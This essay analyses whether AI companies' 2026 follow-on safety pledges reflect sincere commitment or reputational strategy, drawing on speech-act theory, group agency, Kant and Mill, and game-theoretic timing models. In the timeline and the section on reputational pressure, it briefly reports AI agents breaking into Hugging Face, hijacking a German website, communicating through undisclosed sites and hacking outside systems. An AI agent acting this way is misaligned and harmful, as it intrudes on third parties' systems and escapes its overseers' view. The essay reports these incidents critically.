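# Genuine commitment or reputational strategy: how to judge AI companies that back safety rules after others have

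## The announcements of 2026 and the question they raise

In 2026 several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models asked governments for binding safety rules or pledged new safety measures of their own. Some did so within days or hours of a rival. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied on the social network X the same day. The blogger Reece (2026) copied the reply in full in *Pacing the frontier*. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and added that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks. He called Amodei's central pledge "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same.

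In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting a team of embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems and staff. Amodei gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, as an example of a suitable organisation. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help to assess models during training. Amodei also proposed two steps that Anthropic cannot take alone. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach terms with authoritarian ones. Altman's reply matched the pledge on evaluators and endorsed pacing in general, but did not mention either further step.

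A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable models of its time. Altman's reply is a follow-on announcement, a statement of support for a safety rule or measure after another party has taken the lead on it. These announcements are hard to judge because the position is already popular when the company adopts it, and a sincere company would publish much the same words as one that wants the credit. A sincere commitment is an intention to accept a constraint for the sake of safety, even if doing so no longer helps the company's reputation. A company with a reputational strategy backs the constraint to gain credit, and stops when there is no more credit to gain.

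### Who followed whom

The main events of the year were as follows. The details for 19 and 30 November come from UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

- June: Anthropic publishes a framework for regulating advanced AI, alongside an essay by Amodei.
- July: AI agents under test at OpenAI break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.
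- 28 July: employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers publish an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.
- 9 September: OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.
- 12 September: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman replies, and Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, posts "Dario is right".
- Late September: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models.
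- 29 September: AI companies sign the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the US government.
- 19 November: Anthropic lists its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, having raised $81.3 billion.
- 30 November: Amodei publishes a second essay on pacing. A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, propose limits on how far AI should surpass people.

On 13 September, Outlook India reported that Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, was not endorsing Amodei's call for a slowdown.

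Which company led and which followed depends on the issue. On federal law, Anthropic came first. Amodei set out its position in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and the accompanying framework. OpenAI's call came in September, three days before another essay by Amodei, so OpenAI appears to have led only if the June documents are left out. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the June proposals as including mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, OpenAI's September list included testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting. The two sets of proposals overlap considerably.

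Anthropic moved first on embedded evaluators, and OpenAI followed within hours. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei’s call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) places Altman's reply a day after Amodei's essay, but both date from 12 September.

Both chief executives took up the idea of pacing after employees of AI companies had. Reece (2026) noted the employees' letter on his blog on 28 July and quoted its statement that society "may need the option to buy time". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed the letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that deliberate pacing would need. Amodei used their phrase and linked to their letter. Anthropic led on 12 September, but it was following its own staff, since Amodei's essay came days after a public resignation there. Singh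 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon left that week, warning that companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and that Joe Benton had left its safety team shortly before, saying that AI companies invest too little in safety. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) notes that Amodei's essay repeats Coxon's diagnosis point by point without naming him, and differs only on the remedy.

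OpenAI's September pause on its most advanced models came before the delay at Anthropic that Amodei announced on 30 November. By then, Anthropic had put off pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities.

The content of OpenAI's 30 November statement has an earlier source, although the statement looks like another quick reply. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* traces it to a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who called for shared measures of AI progress. Altman and Brockman may have chosen the day with Amodei in mind, but they are unlikely to have come up with the idea that day.

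### Three kinds of announcement

Journalists tend to report all of these statements as "AI company backs safety rules", although the statements commit a company to very different things.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on 9 September for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". But Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out that his document identifies no federal bill. That leaves an outsider with little to check, since a company cannot violate a rule that has not been written, and nobody can say how it would behave once a draft contained a clause it disliked. Anthropic's June framework was more specific and included, for example, a duty to report serious security incidents within 15 days, but it too was a call for legislation that did not yet exist.

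Support for a pending bill ties the company to a particular wording at a particular time, so an outsider can ask when the support came, whether the vote was still open, and whether the text would constrain the company at all. OpenAI's statement of 9 September also endorsed four Californian bills, some of which the company had earlier declined to endorse. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them, SB 813 and AB 1405, that same day, so the endorsement can hardly have decided whether they became law. SB 813 also requires little of OpenAI. According to Diario TI, it provides criteria by which the state can designate independent assessors of AI risk, but does not oblige any developer to hire one. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, which the state must have in place by 2029. The other two bills, on screening orders for synthetic genes and on child safety in companion chatbots, still awaited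 the governor's decision. By June, Anthropic had supported transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois, according to The Decoder.

A company can keep a pledge about its own conduct without waiting for legislation. If it promises evaluators passes and access to internal systems, the evaluators can report whether they received both. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November, but the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

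A single document can contain more than one kind of announcement. Amodei's September essay combined a pledge by Anthropic with a request that governments require other frontier developers to match it. Lehane's text combined federal legislation, state bills, voluntary standards among developers and international coordination. A company can therefore follow others on one item and lead on another, or keep its pledge even if the law it asked for never passes. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to outlaw superintelligent AI, answered Amodei's second essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He is right about laws in force, but a company can start to honour a pledge this month, while a law that nobody has drafted binds no one.

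### Commitment or reputation

If the commitment is genuine, the companies changed their position because the facts changed. The Hugging Face break-in was public, and it worried people at every developer. Amodei, who had thought that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, said he now wanted one because of the break-in and the speed at which AI had begun to help build its successors. OpenAI said it had reconsidered the Californian bills because of a recent jump in capabilities. If several companies learn the same alarming thing in the same summer, their statements will come close together even if none of them is copying the others.

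Companies also have a respectable reason to wait for a rival, since a developer that slows down alone may lose ground to less careful competitors. If each company prefers restraint only if the others show it too, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and a sincere company will speak up as soon as a rival has. OpenAI's statement of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, fits that description. In it, Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and they ask for shared rules so that caution does not put a company at a disadvantage.

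Both companies can also point to sacrifices. OpenAI says that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and it published data on its models' progress that it regards as commercially sensitive. *Altman e Musk endossam fala de CEO da Anthropic* (2026) reports that, on the day of his reply to Amodei, Altman ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, citing the work to be done on safety and on cooperation with governments. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work during its delay. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman wrote of limits on superintelligence that "It is not a natural position for me to be excited about". This evidence is uneven. Altman gave up nothing by describing his own reluctance. The pause did involve a sacrifice, but the estimate of its size comes from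 OpenAI itself, and Altman may have had other reasons to postpone a listing.

The reputational reading starts with the pressure on the companies. OpenAI called for mandatory rules shortly after Reuters reported that its agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites for unsanctioned communication. Company officials had also known for weeks that agents had hijacked a German website, but had not disclosed it. Anthropic disclosed its fourth case of a model hacking an outside system on the same day as OpenAI's call. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and their employees were signing letters and resigning. Staying silent under that pressure would have hurt the companies, and it was easy to call for regulation.

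An article by a climate reporter in The New Republic made the argument about both companies in June, before most of these events. It describes how oil producers took up scientists' warnings once governments seemed ready to act on them. Before the 2015 Paris climate talks, several producers jointly declared support for an effective global agreement, and many backed a worldwide carbon tax that there was no practical way to introduce. They kept lobbying against laws they disliked, and when governments failed to force the transition, most of them retreated from their plans. The parallel suggests that companies can most safely support rules that are unlikely to be adopted, and much of what the AI companies asked for in 2026 was of that sort. Congress had passed no federal framework and was due to adjourn in December. Some of the coordination Amodei wants would require the US government to relax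 antitrust law for competitors. According to Infobae's summary of his September plan, Anthropic commits on its own only to being monitored, while actually slowing down depends on others.

That last criticism was stronger in September, before Anthropic undertook the November delay by itself. The stock listing is also weaker evidence than it looks. Outlook India found no evidence that Amodei had timed his September essay for the offering, and the second essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic raised its money. But a listed company still has a share price to protect, so the dates alone do not settle the question.

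The two readings can both be true. The New Republic's reporter allows that Amodei may believe his warnings, but still regards him as an executive with a financial interest in the rules he proposes. Amodei treats reputation as a tool. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety and one company's good practice obliges the others to copy it. In a passage from his second essay, quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If the method works as described, Anthropic gains recruits from a policy it may hold sincerely, and its rivals adopt the policy to stop losing them. The public could be safer as a result, whatever the rivals' motives.

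A company can profit from its announcement and still be sincere. Sincerity depends on what the company would do if it got no credit, which outsiders cannot observe directly. It is also not obvious what it means for an organisation of several thousand people to intend something. But several observable things bear on whether a company is sincere, and they apply to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI.

One kind of evidence is the timing of a company's support, which can be compared with the record of early and late adopters in other industries. Another is cost. Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it costs the speaker nothing, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that a sincere party can afford but a merely strategic one would find too expensive. A company can also tie its own hands by making it damaging to break the pledge later. A third kind of evidence is who gains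 from the rule, since firms sometimes shape regulation to serve themselves, which is known as regulatory capture. Lobbying also matters, because the company's lobbyists may be working for the rule its chief executive praised, or for a federal law that would displace stricter state laws (pre-emption). Finally, once a pledge falls due, outsiders can see whether the company has changed its practice or adopted the policy in name only.

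## What it means for a company to be sincere

When Altman wrote in September that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had pledged to do, he made a promise. Philosophers of language treat promising as a speech act, something a person does by speaking, like apologising or resigning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, an assertion purports to express a belief and a promise purports to express an intention, so it sounds absurd to promise to read a novel and add that one doesn't intend to. On the philosopher John Searle's account, a promise is sincere if the speaker intends to do the thing promised.

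An insincere promise is still a promise. J. L. Austin, whose mid-twentieth-century work began the study of speech acts, distinguished misfires, in which the act fails to take effect, from abuses, in which it takes effect but falls short of a standard. Someone who names a ship without the authority to do so misfires, and the ship's name does not change. Someone who promises to come to lunch without intending to abuses the practice of promising but is still obliged to come. Outsiders can therefore hold OpenAI to Altman's words without first finding out what he intended.

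The state of mind that sincerity requires depends on the kind of statement a company makes. A call for legislation is a request, and on Searle's account a request is sincere if the speaker wants the listener to act on it. OpenAI's call for mandatory national rules was therefore sincere if OpenAI wanted Congress to pass them, whatever it planned to do in the meantime. Altman's statement that "we need to pace the frontier" is an assertion, which was sincere if he believed it. Of the three, only his pledge on evaluators had to be backed by an intention to do something specific. A critic who calls a company insincere should be able to say whether it lacks the desire, the belief or the intention.

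### Who intends when a company speaks

Searle had individual speakers in mind, and it is less clear where a company's intention lies. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations have intentions of their own, which need not match those of their members. Part of their case comes from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three directors must decide whether to delay a model. They vote on whether its safeguards are too weak, on whether weak safeguards would require a delay, and on the delay itself.

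| | Are the safeguards too weak? | Would weak safeguards require a delay? | Should we delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each director is consistent, the majority inconsistently holds that the safeguards are too weak, that weak safeguards require a delay, and that there should be no delay. A board that wants a coherent policy has to stop settling every question by majority. It could vote only on the two reasons and accept what follows. The company would then delay the model even though two of its three directors oppose a delay, and nobody could discover its policy by asking each director about the delay. List and Pettit conclude that a group that keeps its judgements consistent in some such way, and acts on them, is an agent in its own right. They do not suppose that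 the group has a mind separate from its members, since everything it thinks depends on what the members do under its procedures.

Rozeboom, in *Corporate Moral Credit* (2024), applies a similar idea to motives, which he locates in a company's decision-making procedures. In his view, a firm shows direct concern for a group of people if it has a rule against seriously considering any plan that would significantly harm them, unless the harm is needed to spare others something comparable, and if its staff actively look for better ways to protect them. This is true even if employees follow the rule because they are paid to and the founders wrote it for commercial reasons. At a frontier AI developer, the counterpart might be a rule against releasing any model before the testing team has reported, together with staff whose job is to look for dangers nobody has asked about.

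A later article, *Corporate Sincerity* (Rozeboom, 2025), turns this into a two-part definition. A company is sincere when it says or does something to express that it values a thing, and its valuing that thing actually guides the statement or action. People already argue about real companies in this way. Hobby Lobby, an American retailer, sought a religious exemption from a duty to subsidise certain contraceptives for its employees. Supporters pointed out that it closes all its stores on Sundays. Critics replied that it had spent nearly a decade smuggling historical artefacts out of Iraq, which is hard to reconcile with a commandment against theft. Both sides judged the company by its behaviour in matters where nobody had asked it for a statement.

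Sceptics reply that only people have motives. Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, argues that individual members always cause whatever a corporation does, and that corporations have only "as if" intentions. On this view, saying that a company wants something is like saying that a lawn is thirsty, which may be useful but isn't literally true.

A chief executive might sincerely promise that outside evaluators will see every internal safety report, only for the company's lawyers to strike the clause from the evaluators' contract. The security department might give the evaluators building passes but no computer access, and the release schedule might still leave no time for their findings. For Velasquez, the chief executive is sincere, several other people have not done what he said they would, and there is no further fact about whether "the company" meant it. On Rozeboom's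 definition, the company is insincere although its chief executive is not, because its decision-making gives no weight to outside evaluation. Conversely, a chief executive may sign a pledge for the publicity and pass it to a safety department that has the money and authority to carry it out, in which case the company is more sincere about the pledge than he is.

An outsider does not have to settle this dispute, since on either view they would ask who can stop a release, what staff have been instructed to do, and whether anyone has a budget for it. Velasquez's view has the advantage of directing attention to named people, who can answer questions, while Rozeboom's better explains why a commitment can survive a change of chief executive. On either view, it is worth distinguishing a company that tried to keep its word but ran short of qualified staff from one where nobody told staff to keep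 it.

Sincerity is harder to judge when a company responds quickly. Rozeboom considers both the procedures that produced a decision and those that carried it out. Altman replied to Amodei the same day, too soon for much of OpenAI to have deliberated about that pledge, even if the company had already been discussing pacing in general. When a reply comes that quickly, most of the evidence has to come from what the company did afterwards.

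It is not always clear whether a leader is speaking for the company. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, the newsletter writer Alberto lists Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, among those who expressed support. Outlook India, however, reported that DeepMind was not endorsing the slowdown. One account may be mistaken, or they could both be right if Hassabis was giving an opinion that his laboratory had not adopted.

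### The honest shopkeeper

The classic example of doing right for the wrong reason is a shopkeeper in Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He charges everyone the same price, even a child, because a reputation for fair dealing is good for trade. Kant held that the shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth because he does what duty requires, but not out of duty. Similarly, Kant thought that people whose love of honour happens to lead them to do what is right and useful to all deserve "praise and encouragement", but not esteem. A company that backs a good safety rule to improve its reputation would be in the same position.

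John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that a motive affects the worth of the agent but not whether the act was right. Someone who saves another person from drowning does the right thing, whether from duty or in the hope of a reward. Mill and Kant disagree less than they may seem to, because Kant never said that the shopkeeper's prices were unfair. Rozeboom applies the same distinction to a modern case. In 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, the software company Salesforce promised to double the number of Black employees in its leadership posts and to spend $100 million on Black-owned businesses and suppliers. Even if Salesforce was only protecting itself from criticism, it did what it ought to have done, and people would merely add that it did so for the wrong reasons.

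Mill later distinguished intention from motive, in reply to a critic who described a tyrant rescuing an enemy from the sea in order to torture him. Mill answered that the tyrant's intention, meaning what he sets out to do, makes this a different act from an ordinary rescue. A motive affects the morality of an act only if it changes the act. So a company that admits evaluators for the sake of its reputation, and shows them everything, does the same right act as a sincere company. A company does something different if it admits evaluators so that it can tell regulators they are there, while planning to keep the important records from the evaluators.

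Recent philosophers have loosened Kant's standard. Julia Markovits argued in 2010 that an action has moral worth when the reasons that move the agent are the reasons that make the action right, even if the agent isn't thinking about duty. Nomy Arpaly, who holds a similar view, uses the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong. Huck sees that Jim is a person like himself, which is what makes helping him right, so Huck deserves credit despite his mistaken moral beliefs.

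Outside evaluators are a good idea because they may catch dangers that a company's own staff have missed or played down. On Markovits's account, a company deserves credit for admitting them for this reason, but not for admitting them because a rival just did. A rival's example can matter more when the decision is whether to slow development. If slowing down makes the world safer only when the other leading developers slow down too, then a rival's willingness is part of what makes it right, and "because Anthropic is doing it" could be a good reason. A company in an assurance game like this can cite its rivals' unwillingness as an excuse for waiting to slow down. The excuse is weaker for waiting to admit evaluators, since they can find faults in its models whether or not other companies admit evaluators.

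Rozeboom thinks that responding to the right reasons is not enough for full credit. He compares two people who help someone in need. Charity enjoys helping, as other people enjoy baking bread, while Carey cares about the person in front of her. Both respond to the same need, but Carey seems to deserve more credit. In his view, a company can want profit and a competitive advantage and still act from a motive that deserves credit, as long as concern for the people affected is part of what guides it.

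### If the credit vanished

The definition of a sincere commitment suggests a test, which is whether the company would keep the constraint if journalists, recruits, customers and legislators no longer gave it any credit for doing so. This test gives the right answer in the simplest cases. For example, a company that admitted evaluators only for the publicity would find a reason to stop admitting them once the publicity ended.

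The test fails when either of two motives would have been enough alone. Suppose a company delays a model shortly after a scandal. Its safety board has found the model dangerous and has the power to stop it. Its publicists have found that a release so soon would ruin the company's reputation, and the chief executive would have followed their advice too. The company would still have delayed the model if either the danger or the reputational gain had been absent. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Because neither motive was necessary, imagining one of them gone cannot show which of them moved the company.

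In a more detailed version of the case, the chief executive reads the publicists' memo on Monday and cancels the release that afternoon, a day before the board's report arrives. The company passes the test because the board would have stopped the model on Tuesday, but concern for safety played no part in the decision. On Markovits's account, the delay therefore earns no moral credit. The board's power to stop a release should still reassure anyone worried about the next dangerous model.

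A company that does care can also fail the test. Suppose its investors will accept a delay only if it improves the company's standing. The company is holding back this model because it is dangerous, and would never hold back a safe one for publicity, but without the credit it could not afford the delay. Rival developers would also have less reason to show restraint if nobody admired it, and a sincere company in an assurance game might then give up restraint too. Whoever uses the test should therefore remove only the credit and keep the danger, the rivals' behavior and the company's finances the same.

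The alternative is to use dated memos, minutes and the orders staff received to reconstruct how the company reached its decision. Rozeboom's approach leads to this method, which would expose the chief executive who acted on Monday. Outsiders seldom see such records, so they have to rely on behaviour from periods when it earned less credit, before a subject became popular or after attention had moved on. Alberto, for example, considers Amodei mostly honest, partly because Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. The inference is reasonable but incomplete, since a reputation for caution may have helped Anthropic recruit staff even when the public was paying no attention.

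### Why motive matters

People ask about a company's motives for different reasons, and not all of them require an answer about motive.

A legislator who wants to predict what the company will do when the constraint becomes expensive needs to know how reliable it is and under what conditions. Kant's shopkeeper will treat a child fairly as long as word of cheating would spread and customers could go elsewhere. Similarly, if a contract, a law or the threat of exposure gives a developer a strong reason to keep its evaluators, it will probably keep them, and knowing its motives adds little to the prediction. Even a sincere company may abandon the constraint if it runs out of money or its board replaces the leaders who care about safety.

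Critics of Rozeboom's account might object that if a company's staff and leaders are only doing their jobs, they would hardly resist a change to the procedures that make it considerate. He answers that changing the procedures would change the company's motives, and that how easily an agent's motives change has no bearing on whether it deserves credit for acting on those it has now. He may well be right about credit. But someone deciding whether to leave a danger in the company's hands for ten years has to predict its behavior, and the main thing to know for that is how easily its motives change.

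Another reason to ask whether a company is sincere is to decide how far to believe what it says. When a developer reports that a model could not carry out a dangerous task, readers need to know how often such reports are true. A cynical company may report accurately because whistleblowers and evaluators would catch it if it lied, while a sincere one may run a weak test and believe the result. For this purpose too, it is enough that the company is reliable. Rozeboom would partly disagree. He argues that people with long ties to a company do not merely rely on it, as he relies on his computer, but form bonds of trust and expect goodwill. That is plausible for an employee of ten years, but a regulator reading a test report does not need goodwill if the figures are correct.

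Motive can still help predict what a company will do and judge whether to believe what it says. When nobody can check a company's claims or enforce its pledges, what it wants may be the best available clue to how it will behave. But motive is useful there only as evidence of reliability, and better evidence can replace it.

Motive does matter for praise and blame. Gratitude and admiration depend on why someone acted, so a company that kept its pledge only for the credit deserves neither. The public can still offer what Kant called "encouragement". It can reward the shopkeeper for fair prices so that he keeps them fair, and it can reward a developer for admitting evaluators without first deciding what the developer deserves.

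### Bad motives and good proposals

Rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is a mistake known as the genetic fallacy. One argument for the third-party testing that Amodei proposes is that a developer in a hurry to sell a model is poorly placed to judge its faults. That argument is equally good whether Amodei wrote his essays to lift Anthropic's share price or out of fear. Alberto avoids the fallacy in his commentary. He observes that Anthropic's need to satisfy investors "does not automatically nullify" the possibility that Amodei cares about other things. He takes the essay at face value but still argues that the plan has serious flaws.

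Motive does count as evidence when part of the case rests on the company's word, as with OpenAI's claim about the cost of its September pause. It also counts when the company has chosen the details of the proposal. Many different laws could be called mandatory testing. A company interested mainly in credit has reason to favour one that sounds strict and changes little, while a company concerned about its competitors may favour one that burdens them more. Suspecting such a motive can help a reader decide which clauses to study, but any objection to the proposal still has to rest on what those clauses say.

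A company's motive also matters when other people cite its support as an argument for a rule. "Even the AI companies are asking for regulation" sounds persuasive because people do not usually ask for restrictions on themselves. If the companies expect to gain from the rule, their support is much weaker evidence that the rule is needed. The case for it then depends on other reasons, which may be adequate.

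### The dispute over virtue signalling

The usual insult for a public stand taken for credit is "virtue signalling". Tosi and Warmke gave the most influential account of what is wrong with it in *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), which defines grandstanding as the use of public discourse for moral self-promotion. On this account, as Fanciullo and Hill set it out in *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, a grandstander wants others to think well of her morally and speaks largely to bring that about. This desire need not be her only or strongest motive, but it must be strong enough that she would be disappointed if nobody came to think better of her.

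Executives who admit evaluators and then read hostile coverage may be bitterly disappointed and keep the evaluators anyway. They would count as grandstanders, but their commitment would still be sincere. Fanciullo and Hill describe people like this as "whole-hearted" grandstanders, who want recognition but also believe in the cause. "Half-hearted" grandstanders have no strong view and will probably make no sacrifices, and "cold-hearted" ones do not believe what they are saying. Much of the argument about AI companies is about which of these descriptions fits, since hardly anyone doubts that the companies want to be admired.

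Tosi and Warmke think that grandstanding damages public debate even when the cause is good. Speakers pile on, repeating what others have said in order to be seen on the right side, or they make ever stronger claims to outdo one another. Audiences grow cynical about moral talk in general. Altman's reply in September could have passed for piling on if it had only agreed with Amodei, but it also included a pledge that OpenAI had not made before.

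The philosopher Neil Levy replied that virtue signalling is mostly a good thing. According to Fanciullo and Hill's summary, he makes three main points. First, signals provide higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how reliable a judgement is. A stranger who gives directions confidently is a better guide than one who hesitates, and a view deserves more weight when many people hold it. Second, Levy argues that signals help people find trustworthy partners, especially when the signals are hard to fake or expose the speaker to condemnation for backsliding. Third, he denies that signallers must be hypocrites. Fasting may serve to show fellow believers that someone is committed, but it doesn't follow that the person fasts in order to show it.

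Fanciullo and Hill answer that these benefits come from something simpler, norm signalling, which is the plain expression of commitment to a norm. A person can express that commitment, and even make sacrifices for it, without wanting admiration. Wanting admiration adds nothing useful and may do harm, because listeners can no longer assume that a speaker says what she believes. This point about evidence also applies to AI companies. Developers see their own systems from the inside, so if five of them independently conclude that the systems need outside testing, legislators have evidence that they do. If only one reached that conclusion and the others joined in because silence looked bad, the other four add little to that evidence.

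Evan Westra offers a defence that fits these companies better. He argues that most people act from a mixture of moral and selfish reasons, and that a good norm spreads faster if it can draw on both. His example is the criticism of frequent flying, which a few people began out of conviction and others probably took up partly for their reputations. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on the same mechanism. Fanciullo and Hill respond that the mechanism works just as well for bad norms, since people move towards whatever their own group admires. How much the race improves safety therefore depends on how well recruits and customers can judge developers' safety work. If they are impressed by long safety documents and cannot tell a rigorous test from a weak one, developers competing for their good opinion will write long documents rather than improve their tests.

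Observers are not especially good at judging sincerity. *Virtue Discounting* found that people tend to see a good deed as less virtuous when others can observe it. The paper describes this as a paradox, because people must see a good example to learn from it, but being seen makes the motive look worse. A company that wants to persuade Congress or its competitors has to speak in public, so it will attract this suspicion whether it deserves it or not. Flowerree and Satta (2024) argue in *Moral Grandstanding and the Norms of Moral Discourse* that people generally cannot recognise grandstanding reliably and are usually unjustified in accusing others of it. They recommend attending to the reasons people give and to whether their actions show respect. OpenAI said it changed its mind about the Californian bills because of a jump in capabilities. Outsiders can ask whether that jump took place, and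 whether it bears on what the bills require, without knowing what anyone at OpenAI hoped to gain.

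## What the timing of an announcement can show

Outsiders cannot see why a company supported a safety rule, but they can usually find out when it did and whether anyone else had done so first. Critics tend to treat late support as a sign of insincerity. Whether they are right depends on how often a sincere company would also have been late, and a small calculation shows how much that frequency matters.

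### Leading, following and staying silent

Suppose every company is either sincere or strategic, and an observer initially considers the two equally likely. When a new safety measure comes up, a company can lead, follow another company or stay silent. The probabilities below are invented and describe Case A, in which a company is in a position to go first.

| Case A | Sincere company | Strategic company | Chance that a company acting this way is sincere |
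|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% |
| Follows | 0.50 | 0.60 | 45% |
| Stays silent | 0.20 | 0.35 | 36% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. For a company that follows, the calculation is:

(0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 0.25 / 0.55 ≈ 45%

In a hypothetical group of 200 companies, half are sincere and half are strategic. Fifty sincere companies and 60 strategic ones follow, so 50 of the 110 followers are sincere. Only 35 companies lead, and 30 of those are sincere.

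In Case A, leading is strong evidence of sincerity because a sincere company is six times as likely to lead as an insincere one. Following lowers the observer's probability that the company is sincere only from 50% to 45%, which is hardly enough to support an accusation.

In Case B, a company that accepts the constraint before others do loses its customers and then its investors, so even most sincere companies wait. The numbers for the strategic company don't change.

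| Case B | Sincere company | Strategic company | Chance that a company acting this way is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | 0.10 | 0.05 | 67% |
| Follows | 0.80 | 0.60 | 57% |
| Stays silent | 0.10 | 0.35 | 22% |

Following now raises the estimate from 50% to 57%. The follower's statement is the same, but the observer has learned that sincere companies had a good reason to wait.

Leading is weaker evidence of sincerity in Case B, even though it harms a company more, because the example keeps the strategic company's behaviour fixed. Ruinous harm would probably deter strategic companies too. If they led with probability 0.01, followed with probability 0.62 and stayed silent with probability 0.37, a leader would be 91% likely to be sincere. The probability that a follower is sincere would fall only slightly, from 57% to 56%.

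An observer who thinks Case A and Case B equally likely should put the chance that a follower is sincere at 52%, almost exactly where he started. His starting point matters far more than the timing, so two people who start far apart will not settle their disagreement by arguing about who spoke first. A sceptic who starts by thinking that only one company in five is sincere would end at 17% in Case A and 25% in Case B, while someone who starts at 80% would end at 77% in Case A and 84% in Case B.

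Following is therefore weak evidence, and even its direction depends on the price of leading.

### The price of going first

The assurance game is one way to explain that loss. Two developers each choose whether to hold back or race. The numbers, again invented, are the first developer's payoffs, and the second faces the same choice.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
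| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both developers do best if both hold back, but one that holds back alone gets nothing. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing if p is at least two-thirds.

A developer that thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold back will race, because racing is worth 2.5 and holding back only 2. If the rival then makes a pledge that raises the probability to 80%, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. The developer switches to holding back within a day, though its values haven't changed. A leader's pledge can therefore make a sincere developer willing to follow.

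Two of the chief executives had described such a position months before. According to The Business Times' *The lab leaders want to slow down on AI*, an interviewer at Davos asked Amodei and Hassabis on 22 January 2026 whether they would welcome slower development. Hassabis thought that "a slightly slower pace" might be good, and Amodei said, "I would prefer that." Neither had slowed down alone. Developers in an assurance game would behave this way, although saying yes on a stage required no sacrifice from either man.

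The pledge has to be believable, but a developer that intends to race has a reason to make a pledge it doesn't mean. In the table, it gets 3 if its rival holds back and 2 if the rival races, so it too would like its rival to expect restraint. Amodei's September proposal addresses this by putting evaluators first, and he calls them the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

If the 3 were a 5, racing against a restrained rival would have a higher payoff than restraint by both. Racing would then be worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from restraint for every possible value of p. A developer would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, so no pledge could help. An enforced penalty of more than 1 for racing would bring the 5 below 4 and restore the assurance game, and a penalty of more than 2 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did.

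A company's claim that it is waiting for others becomes easier to test once a rival has held back. Until then, outsiders can't tell a sincere developer from one that would race regardless but says it is waiting because that sounds better. Once the rival holds back, the sincere developer follows, while the other finds a new condition.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), analyzes a much fuller version of this game and was prompted by Amodei's essay. Two firms that care only about profit choose at every moment how fast to improve their technology, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

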